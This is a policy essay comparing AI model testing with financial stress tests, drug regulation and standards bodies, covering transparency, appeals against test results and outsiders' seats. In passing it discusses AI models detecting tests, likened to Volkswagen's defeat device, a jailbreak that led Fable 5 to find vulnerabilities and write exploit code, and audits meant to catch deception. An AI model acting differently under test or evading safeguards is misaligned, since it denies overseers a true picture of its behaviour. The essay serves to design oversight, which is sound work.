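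The proposal followed in October 2025. In the Federal Reserve's announcement (2025), Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman said regulators should not set capital requirements in a way "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". The Fed would publish the models' equations, variables, assumptions and rationales, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. It would also take its snapshot of each bank's books on 30 September instead of 31 December, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025). An earlier snapshot makes it harder for a bank to rearrange its books after seeing a draft scenario. An AI testing body could do the same by saving an unchangeable copy of the model before revealing anything about that round's test.

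The Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

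Barr cast the only vote against. In February, Barr (2026), *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, had already pointed to an early drawback, the Fed's plan to freeze the banks' capital buffers at their old levels instead of updating them with the 2026 test. One transitional year isn't enough to show that the test will stagnate, and nobody will know whether the models have weakened until they have been through several rounds of comments or a real recession.

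Barr's compromise may be the most useful part of the dispute for AI. He would remove the legal argument for publishing the models by no longer using the results to set capital requirements directly, and he would raise the fixed requirements to compensate. An AI testing body faces a similar choice. Developers have a strong claim to know the rule in detail if a score automatically delays a release or triggers a duty, but the body can keep more of the test secret if the score only informs a decision that someone else must justify.

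This problem is also easier for AI testers than for the Fed. A bank can gain a lot from knowing the Fed's equations, because it can use them to work out exactly how the Fed will treat each asset. A developer gains much less from knowing that the pass mark is 40 tasks out of 200, as long as it doesn't know the tasks.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Keeping test questions secret helps little if the product can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that did this. The official American emissions test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds, so the software could detect it from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. When it detected the test, it ran the emissions controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

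The laboratory tests missed this for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and published their measurements in 2014. Volkswagen admitted to regulators in September 2015 that it had installed the software.

An AI model may detect a test by itself, without anyone installing anything, from clues such as an artificial-looking company network or a task that is too tidy. The testing body could do the equivalent of a road test by trying the released model through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer which ones, and comparing the results with those from before release. A large gap would be a reason to investigate. The body could disclose that it does this, and even publish the method, while keeping the accounts and dates secret. This wouldn't work for a model that the developer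 uses only internally, where testers would need much more intrusive access.

### How the FDA publishes its reasons

After the FDA approves a new medicine, it posts its scientists' reviews online with trade secrets and other confidential details blacked out. Readers can see when the scientists disagreed. For example, the documents on Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug approved in 2021, showed that the agency's own statistical reviewers had opposed approval. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a political appointee to overrule testers quietly.

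The FDA used to keep its rejection letters secret, so companies could describe them as they liked. In a 2015 BMJ study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 letters with the companies' announcements. The companies had announced nothing about 11 of the rejections, and their press releases covered only 14% of the points in the letters. In 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters and promised to release new ones soon after sending them.

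This is a good precedent for AI because a developer has most to gain from a vague announcement when its model fails a test. A company could attribute a delay to "final improvements" when testers had found that the model could plan an attack on a power grid. The testing body would sometimes have to wait before publishing its reasons, for example until the developer had fixed a weakness that attackers could use. It could set a maximum delay in advance and publish the date of the decision immediately. The written reasons would also give the developer something specific to contest on appeal.

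### How much access a result needs

A report that testers found no dangerous ability could be based on three weeks of work through a public interface or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell the difference.

| Level | Typical access | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks with several versions of one system, its intermediate reasoning and some internal information; auditors can switch some filters off | No glaring problem in that system, if the company's statements are true |
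| 2: moderate | Months, with a partial view of the model's internals, extensive internal records and staff interviews | Auditors have repeated some of the company's tests and compared its policies with its practice |
| 3: high | Several years, with full access to every model and authority to examine any concern | Auditors can speak about the whole company with much more confidence |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Auditors can rule out serious deception |

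Only level 1 was achievable in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. They expected level 2 by about the middle of that year and thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027 if people invested in them soon. They recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

With Level 1 access, a testing body can detect abilities that show up under standard tests, but not secret training runs, deliberate concealment, or abilities that only emerge with sophisticated prompting. If it had only this access and called a model "safe", it would be claiming far more than it knew.

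A finding can also be true but misleading. Auditors might examine a company's safest public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change.

Brundage and his co-authors would let auditors and companies publish shortened or redacted versions of audit reports, and give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. That is sensible, but a company doing the redacting could remove criticism along with trade secrets. The auditor should make the cuts, and a vetted reviewer should compare the two versions. Brundage has an interest in demand for deeper audits because he founded AVERI, and so do the several co-authors who work for evaluators.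 Their scale for grading the depth of audits is still useful, partly because it would oblige evaluators to disclose when an audit was shallow.

Britain's AI Security Institute has published a good deal of its work, though no law requires it to. In May 2024 it released results for five models, identified only by colour, and made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. By November it was naming models, in a joint report with its American counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report covered biological and cyber abilities, software development and how well the safeguards held up. The institute has continued to publish results for named models.

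Outsiders can learn a lot from such reports, including how the testers worked, but they can't tell what the institute has left out. If the institute had to list every test it begins and give a reason for each result it withholds, outsiders could see whether it was withholding one developer's bad results more often than another's.

### The framework nobody can read

The American voluntary review meets almost no part of the definition of a reviewable criterion. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished the framework for the review by its 1 August 2026 deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

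Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, asked for the documents on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, objected that the government was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, noted that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

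The government refused that one in a letter of 30 October, which The Information reported in early November. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. An index of them appears in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

- The framework itself is seven pages long and carries the date 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order discusses the legal authority for the framework.
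- The other 28 records are mostly emails telling developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

The government's grounds include national security, confidential business information and legal advice. The letter warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether these grounds are valid.

Keeping the partners' names secret is easy to defend, because they came from developers' confidential customer lists and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful model would be useful to spies. Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. It is seven pages long, which leaves little room for test questions or dangerous findings. The government could black out any sensitive passages and publish the rest, but it maintains that it cannot reasonably separate out any part for release.

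The public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers, what developers are asked to do or who takes part. If the government delayed one company's model and let a rival's proceed, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had applied the same rule to both. This is particularly awkward after the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

California's SB 53, by contrast, lets developers design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and empowers public bodies to check it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach in detail. Developers can still write vague documents, but outsiders can at least read the law and compare different companies' disclosures.

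### Can cleared outsiders check secret work?

The case for secrecy is stronger in AI than in finance. The Council on Foreign Relations article, co-written by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national-security asset. An AI test can produce such information, since a report explaining how a model broke into a hardened network is close to a manual for doing it. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for espionage.

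That argument is much stronger for findings and questions than for rules. An attacker learns little from a scoring formula or from the number of retests a developer may have. The case is less clear for thresholds, because a hostile government can learn from a published threshold roughly what American officials consider dangerous. But developers also learn from it what they must do, and if they have to guess the threshold, officials have a great deal of discretion.

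Material that has to stay secret could be reviewed by outsiders with security clearances instead of being published. They could rerun a sample of tests, check whether the testing body followed its own rules, and compare how it treated different developers. Then they could publish their conclusions without the dangerous details.

The United States has done something like this with surveillance. After Edward Snowden exposed the government's secret bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members hold clearances, examined classified evidence about the programme. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the country in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Officials had every reason to dispute that finding, but the board made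 it public. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

But it began its review only after a leak, and its members were no safer in their jobs than the officials they checked. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, which left it without a quorum. The executive branch also decides who gets a clearance, so a government that disliked an AI reviewer could deny them one. Congress could reduce this risk by having its own audit office, the Government Accountability Office, choose the reviewers, and by setting a deadline for clearance decisions. A private testing body would have to write the reviewers' access into its founding rules, since its members could otherwise withdraw that access after an unwelcome report.

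## Appeals against test results and rulings

An appeal lets someone who thinks a testing body's decision is wrong ask another person or body to change it. Outside reviewers can report that the testing body broke its own rules, but their report doesn't reverse the decision. However, a badly designed appeal system mostly helps rich companies wear the testing body down.

### The parts of an appeal

The rules have to specify which decisions people can appeal, who can appeal them, who hears the appeal and by when. They also have to specify how closely the appeal body re-examines a decision (the standard of review) and whether the decision stands during the appeal. Whether it stands should depend on what the appeal is about.

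| Decision | Who might appeal | Sensible default during the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| A model counts as frontier | Its developer | The duties apply, since most of them only cost money |
| A model fails a test | Its developer | The result stands, marked as disputed |
| The body bans a release | The developer or its customers | The ban stands, with short deadlines |
| A model passes | Researchers, rivals, people at risk | A hosted model can go on sale, but an open-weight one waits |
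| An evaluator loses its licence | The evaluator | It takes on no new work |

Open-weight models need different treatment because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off if a passing test result turns out to be wrong.

The standard of review can decide the outcome of an appeal. Suppose the frontier threshold is again 40 tasks out of 200. One model solves 41, and its developer argues that the testers wrongly counted two of them. Under the narrowest standard, the appeal body asks only whether the testers followed their published scoring procedure. Under a broader one, it asks whether a competent tester could reasonably have counted those two tasks. If it decides afresh, it scores the two tasks itself, and the model may end up with 39. Deciding afresh corrects more mistakes but requires an appeal body with nearly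 as much expertise as the testers.

Internal reconsideration, in which the same organisation reviews its own decision, is quick and good at catching slips such as a mis-scored task. It offers little protection if a developer or minister has already captured the organisation. An independent expert board can redo the science without having to defend the first decision, though in AI it would recruit from the same small pool as everyone else. Courts are harder to capture and can order a government to reverse a decision, but few judges can tell a good biological test from a bad one. They tend to defer on the science and ask whether officials had the legal power to act and followed a fair procedure. Some regulators combine these routes, as FINRA does with internal panels, the SEC and the federal courts.

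### New rapporteurs at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency advises the European Commission on whether to authorise new medicines. Two members of its scientific committee, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead the assessment of each application, and the whole committee then adopts an opinion. A company that disagrees can ask for a re-examination:

1. It has 15 days from receiving the opinion to give notice, and 60 days from the same date to send its detailed grounds.
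2. The committee appoints a different rapporteur and, where needed, a different co-rapporteur.
3. The committee has 60 days from receiving the grounds to adopt a final opinion. It looks only at the points the company raised and the data that existed at the time of the first opinion. The company can ask it to consult a group of outside experts.

The process takes about four months. The people leading the work have no earlier assessment of their own to defend, but the rest of the voting committee is the same, so the committee is still reconsidering its own decision.

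In July 2024 the committee recommended refusing lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November, after a re-examination, it recommended the drug for a narrower group of patients, excluding people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of these side effects. An appeal over an AI model could also end in a compromise. If testers think a model is too dangerous for the public, for example, it could go to a limited set of customers.

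The case of ataluren, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, shows why it matters whether a product can stay on sale during an appeal. The drug was already on sale when the committee recommended against renewing its authorisation in September 2023. The committee confirmed that view after a re-examination, then reached the same conclusion twice more after the Commission asked it to reconsider. The drug stayed on sale until the Commission declined to renew the authorisation in March 2025, about 18 months after the first negative opinion.

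### The chemicals agency's Board of Appeal

The European Chemicals Agency can order a company to do further safety studies on a substance it sells. The company has three months to appeal. The agency's executive director then has 30 days to correct the decision, which allows obvious mistakes to be fixed without a hearing. If the director does not correct it, the case goes to a Board of Appeal with a chair and two other members, who have legal and technical expertise.

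The board is part of the agency, but its members serve five-year terms, can do no other work for the agency and take no instructions. Only the Commission can remove them, and only on serious grounds. They can replace the agency's decision with their own or send it back. In 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that they must decide whether the company's arguments reveal an error, even one that isn't glaring, but don't have to repeat the agency's whole scientific assessment. This check is stricter than the court's own, and it is possible only because the board has scientific members.

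An appeal suspends the decision, which is the weakness of this route. In September 2014 the agency asked for more studies on triclosan, an antibacterial then common in soap and toothpaste. BASF Grenzach appealed, and didn't have to produce the studies during the 27 months before the board ruled. The board upheld most of the request in December 2016, and the company went to the General Court and lost in September 2019. A frontier model may be obsolete within 27 months, so a developer that could suspend its duties for that long might never have to perform them.

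### Contesting systemic-risk status under Article 52

The AI Act lets developers contest the classification of their model as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model reaches the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. With the notification, it can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no such risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands.

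The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but no earlier than six months after the decision, and only for detailed reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission's reassessment procedure works reasonably well for a model that has fallen behind the frontier. It doesn't help a developer whose model the Commission misjudged from the start, because requests must give new reasons and a mistake in the original decision doesn't count as one. That developer must challenge the decision in the General Court within two months, and its duties continue in the meantime unless the court suspends them. Article 52 doesn't provide for an independent expert board,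 so the only reviewers are the Commission itself and judges who will probably defer to it on the science.

Only the developer can ask for a reassessment under Article 52. An outside researcher who thinks the Commission wrongly accepted a developer's arguments has no equivalent right, though the scientific panel can raise an alert.

### How the US government withdrew two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so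 it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government cited national security. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The concern turned out to come from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 around its safeguards, and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

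The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and easy to find with other public models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared the Amazon report, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

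Anthropic later supported its position with test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that all eight other models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including some much weaker ones. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have a detailed account from only one side.

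### What recourse Anthropic had

Export-control rules do include an appeal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, anyone directly harmed by one of the bureau's actions has 45 days to appeal to the bureau's own under secretary. The under secretary can refuse a hearing but must decide within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons. The original action stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it, and the under secretary's decision on the appeal is final.

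Such an appeal would have been an odd way to contest the June letter, even if the rules covered it. The letter came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, so the official deciding the appeal, Jeffrey Kessler, would have been ruling on a decision by the head of his own department. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler later told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one. The ban also ended well before the 45-day deadline for filing an appeal.

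The same bureau has a better appeals procedure for another kind of emergency. It can issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a suspected violator off from American exports for up to 180 days at first. Under the definitions in *§ 766.2*, an administrative law judge hears appeals against these orders. The judge only recommends an outcome to the under secretary, but someone other than the official who made the decision examines the evidence.

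Going to court would have been difficult too. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions, but *50 U.S.C. § 4821* largely exempts export controls from the act's judicial review sections. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Judges would then mostly examine the limits of the department's authority, and might never decide whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

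The government's claim of legal authority was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet applied it to all foreign nationals. It also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although the bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and Fable users never receive the model's weights or code. The department's best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on many of its answers, a problem Anthropic has warned about.

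No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and asked for an injunction because its product depended on Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls seven days later, so an injunction was no longer needed.

Negotiation got the ban lifted. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reported that within days, Anthropic's executives were meeting officials in Washington and dozens of security experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June,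 and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was still available only to American organisations that the government had approved.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power for testing and research. Some of this extended existing cooperation, and it may well improve testing. But a company whose best products were off the market could not bargain freely. An appeal panel could have lifted the ban or upheld it, and would have had to explain why. After a private settlement, other developers can only guess what they would have to do in the same position.

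### Why critics call it licensing

The president's order of early June formally ruled out licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that a licensing system emerged anyway, through a series of steps. Once Anthropic's models were off the market, OpenAI accepted the government's limits on GPT-5.6, which Sam Altman called "bad news", and on 8 July the administration approved a broad launch. A developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic will probably treat the government's next request as an order.

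The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the administration, but the argument doesn't depend on its politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on 26 June. A Just Security commentary on the order had predicted that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The administration found a statute that was at least plausible and that largely prevents judicial review.

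A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Developers in the summer of 2026 needed something close to permission but had neither protection, so calling the arrangement "licensing" is in one respect too generous. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell whether a participating developer could still share its models with foreign governments.

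### What happens if only developers can appeal

Giving developers a proper appeal would have been fairer to Anthropic, but it could make the public less safe if nobody else can appeal. Suppose a body tests 200 models, of which 40 are dangerous and 160 are acceptable, and its test is wrong 10% of the time in each direction. It fails 52 models, of which 36 are dangerous and 16 are acceptable. It also passes 4 dangerous models.

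The developers of all 52 blocked models appeal. The panel is fairly accurate, clearing 12 of the 16 acceptable models and wrongly clearing only 4 of the 36 dangerous ones. Appeals reduce the number of acceptable models blocked from 16 to 4, but double the number of dangerous models released from 4 to 8.

The panel reduces total mistakes from 20 to 12, with 12 fewer acceptable models wrongly blocked but 4 more dangerous models released. The public is still worse off if a dangerous release does more than three times as much harm as wrongly blocking an acceptable model, which is surely the case for a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

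The panel never sees a dangerous model that passed, so its rulings can increase the number of dangerous releases but not reduce it, even though the panel has no bias towards developers. This wouldn't be apparent from the success rate of appeals. Developers win 16 of their 52 appeals, or 31%, and that figure combines the 12 wins they deserved with the 4 they didn't.

When only developers can appeal, the appeal rules can also bias the original decisions. Testers who fail a model can expect weeks of hearings and possibly a public reversal, which they can avoid by passing it. This gives them a reason to pass models in doubtful cases, even if nobody lobbies them to. Developers may well lobby to keep these appeal rules.

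The obvious remedy is to let outsiders appeal passes, but if they appeal all of them, the panel would block many acceptable models. Of the 148 models that passed, 144 are acceptable. The panel wrongly rules against acceptable models a quarter of the time, so it would block another 36. Suppose instead that outsiders need some evidence of danger before the panel will hear them, and that they challenge 11 models, 3 of which are dangerous. If the panel is as accurate as before, it would wrongly block 2 of the 8 acceptable models.

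| Who can appeal | Acceptable models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 4 |
| Only developers | 4 | 8 |
| Developers, plus outsiders against every original pass | 40 | About 4 |
| Developers, plus outsiders against 11 passes | 6 | About 5 |

With the evidence requirement, outsiders prevent about three dangerous releases and cause two wrongful blocks. Most of the dangerous models still released are the four that the panel itself cleared for release. Outsiders could reduce that number by giving evidence in developers' appeals. The chemicals agency's Board of Appeal lets people with an interest in the result intervene, and animal-welfare groups have done so in cases about animal studies.

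Outsiders can challenge a test result only if they know enough to find mistakes in it. A researcher can probe a hosted model once it is on sale, but has to judge an unreleased one from the testing body's published reasons. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore have to wait, perhaps for two weeks, between the body publishing its result and releasing the weights, so that outsiders had time to challenge the result. The wait would be a burden on open-weight developers, and their competitors could abuse it by filing weak challenges.

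EU environmental law offers a model for limiting such challenges. Environmental groups have eight weeks to ask an EU institution to review certain decisions, and normally get an answer within 16 weeks. A group qualifies if it is independent, non-profit and more than two years old, and exists mainly to protect the environment. A similar rule for AI would exclude rival developers but not non-profits they had paid, so challengers should also have to disclose their funding.

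### Fairness and delay

A large developer can spend more on one appeal than a small testing body spends on its lawyers in a year. If the appeal suspends the decision, the developer benefits from the delay even if it loses, as the triclosan case suggests. The body may start avoiding decisions it would have to defend. These are good reasons not to suspend decisions automatically, but appeals are still needed because without them a government could punish a company it dislikes and never have to justify itself.

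When the decision stands during the appeal, delay hurts the developer instead, especially a smaller one. A start-up with only one model may run out of money before it wins, while a company with several can sell the others. Short deadlines are therefore fairer to both sides than suspending every decision under appeal or suspending none. If the medicines agency can re-examine a drug in about four months, a panel could probably re-score a disputed AI test within a few weeks, provided the testing body has kept an unchanged copy of the model.

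The medicines agency's limit on new data would also help. A developer that has improved its safeguards since the test should ask for a new test, because the original decision may have been right about the version the testers saw. A panel hearing AI appeals would need one exception, allowing the original test to be rerun when the dispute is about chance or scoring. The panel could defer to the testers where they followed their published method and look much more closely where they departed from it. That would give developers fewer chances to dispute technical details and make it riskier for officials to bend the rules for one company.

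### Emergency orders that lapse

If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks described, waiting weeks for a hearing would have been reckless. A government needs some power to act before its decision is reviewed. The risk is that an emergency measure stays in force only because nobody can make officials defend it. In an ordinary appeal, the company has to start the case and usually has to show that the decision was wrong. If the order expires by default, officials who want to keep it have to take their evidence to a court or panel before the deadline.

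In American courts, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke a certificate with immediate effect, but the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60.

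Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar in its June policy framework. A government agency would normally have to sue to restrict a model. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act at once, but its order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic benefits from such limits, but Conner, who does not sell models, also wants any power to restrict models to be temporary and open to judicial review.

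A 14-day limit would not have changed the timing of the June case much. The order would have expired on 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5 and four days before it lifted the controls altogether. But to keep the order in force for longer, officials would have had to put their evidence before an independent judge, who would have ruled on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. If the evidence was classified, the judge could have heard it in private, with security-cleared experts trying the same technique on other models.

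The limit also has to suit the danger. Two weeks may be enough to test one jailbreak but far too short to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A dangerous model also should not return to the market because a court was busy. The judge could extend the order for a fixed period if officials show what work remains and why they couldn't finish it sooner. Officials should not be able to issue a fresh order on the same evidence when the first expires, since they could then keep a model off the market indefinitely without proving their case.

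## Seats for academics and civil society

Outsiders may achieve more by helping the testing body choose what to test and where to set the thresholds than by appealing, since an appeal can only correct a decision already made. Academics and civil society groups, such as consumer organisations and trade unions, are the usual candidates for seats because they don't sell models. Seats for smaller developers raise different problems because those companies sell models themselves.

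### Consultation, seats, votes and vetoes

A promise to give outsiders "a voice" can mean anything from a comment form to a veto.

| Role | What outsiders can do | How the body can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Comment on a draft | Thank them and change nothing |
| Seat without a vote | Read the papers and argue in meetings | Settle the matter before the meeting |
| Vote | Help decide the result | Keep them in a small minority |
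| Veto | Block a decision alone | Move the decision somewhere the veto doesn't apply |

A vote can give outsiders very little influence. If they hold two of a board's nine seats, they can change the result only when the other seven members split four to three.

A veto is much stronger, but a veto over everything would let one group block any new test. A safer veto would apply only when the body wants to drop a test or relax a threshold. That would guard against a gradual weakening of the rules, though some outdated tests would probably stay in use too long.

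### Who chooses the representatives?

If a testing body appoints its own academic and civil society members, it can choose agreeable ones, and they may hold back criticism in order to be reappointed. Letting civil society groups elect their representatives avoids this, but someone still has to decide which groups can vote.

It also matters whom the representatives answer to. Union members can vote out an official who ignores them, but the public can't vote out a professor. This is fine if the professor is there to judge evidence, and less so if the professor is supposed to speak for the public. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that the public wants independent standards, but a board member can't use it to decide how to vote on the threshold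 for a biological test.

Academic and civil society representatives also need funding. Developers pay their engineers to attend meetings, while an academic gives up research time and a small charity may have nobody to spare. Checking a test result properly can take a specialist several weeks, so a seat without technical help may be of little use.

### The one-third rule

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write technical standards in the United States. ANSI (2025) requires these organisations to let anyone with a direct and material interest take part, and fees must not be an undue barrier. Each organisation sorts the members of its voting committees by interest, considering at least producers, users and a "general interest" category. By the usual criteria, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards,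 or a majority on other committees.

The cap is flexible. ANSI describes it as the "historical" criterion and can approve a different formula. A committee that exceeds it has to look for more members from other categories. ANSI also forbids any interest from dominating the process, but requires a test for dominance only if an interested party complains in writing. Other organisations' rules vary, and Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) note in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that balance has no generally accepted definition.

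Even a strict cap works only if the other members turn up. ANSI's example of a voting rule requires more than half of the committee to vote, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, to be in favour. Suppose an AI safety committee has 30 members, including ten developer representatives who vote together.

| Who votes | Result |
|---|---|
| All 30, with only the developers against | 20 to 10, exactly two-thirds, so the standard passes |
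| The same, but one other member abstains | 19 to 10, or 65.5%, so it fails |
| Only 16, with the developers in favour, five against and one abstaining | 10 to 5, so it passes |

The developers can therefore block a standard if a single other member abstains. If 14 members don't vote and one more abstains, the developers can also pass a standard that all the remaining voters oppose. ANSI requires committees to let absent members vote, so nobody has to travel. But members still need time to read the draft, and developers can pay people to read it.

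Membership categories can also hide a member's dependence on a developer. A company that builds its products on a developer's model counts as a user, but it may not want to annoy its supplier. ANSI classifies consultants by the interests they represent and requires members to disclose sponsors, but it defines a sponsor as an organisation that pays specifically for someone's participation. Under this definition, a professor whose laboratory runs on a developer's grant would have no sponsor if the university paid for the committee work. An AI testing body should ask members about all research funding and donated computing power.

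### How steel producers packed a vote

In 1980, American steel producers won a standards vote by recruiting new voters. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed builders to run wires through steel tubing. A manufacturer of plastic tubing asked the association to allow its product too, and an expert panel agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

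The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and paid more than $100,000 for their fees and travel. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) describes how group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

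The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel group had circumvented its rules without violating them. The plastics company sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, to be tripled. The steel company claimed the immunity that protects people who lobby a government, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim. The association had no official authority, and obeying its rules was no defence when those rules failed to stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

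The jury also found that the steel company acted partly on a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire. The members should have decided the question on the evidence, which few of the recruits had brought with them. AI developers could likewise pack a vote over a danger they sincerely believe in.

Fixed seats would have prevented this tactic, but a developer could still help friendly groups win those seats. A lawsuit is a slow remedy; in this case, the Supreme Court ruled eight years after the vote.

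### The committee that writes Europe's AI standards

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows officially approved technical standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The standards cover high-risk uses of AI in areas such as education and critical infrastructure, not tests of frontier models, but JTC 21 has struggled with the same questions about representation that a testing body would face.

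Its membership is not public. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 apparent members, mostly through LinkedIn.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The European Commission gave very different figures, based on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group started in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts in the results.

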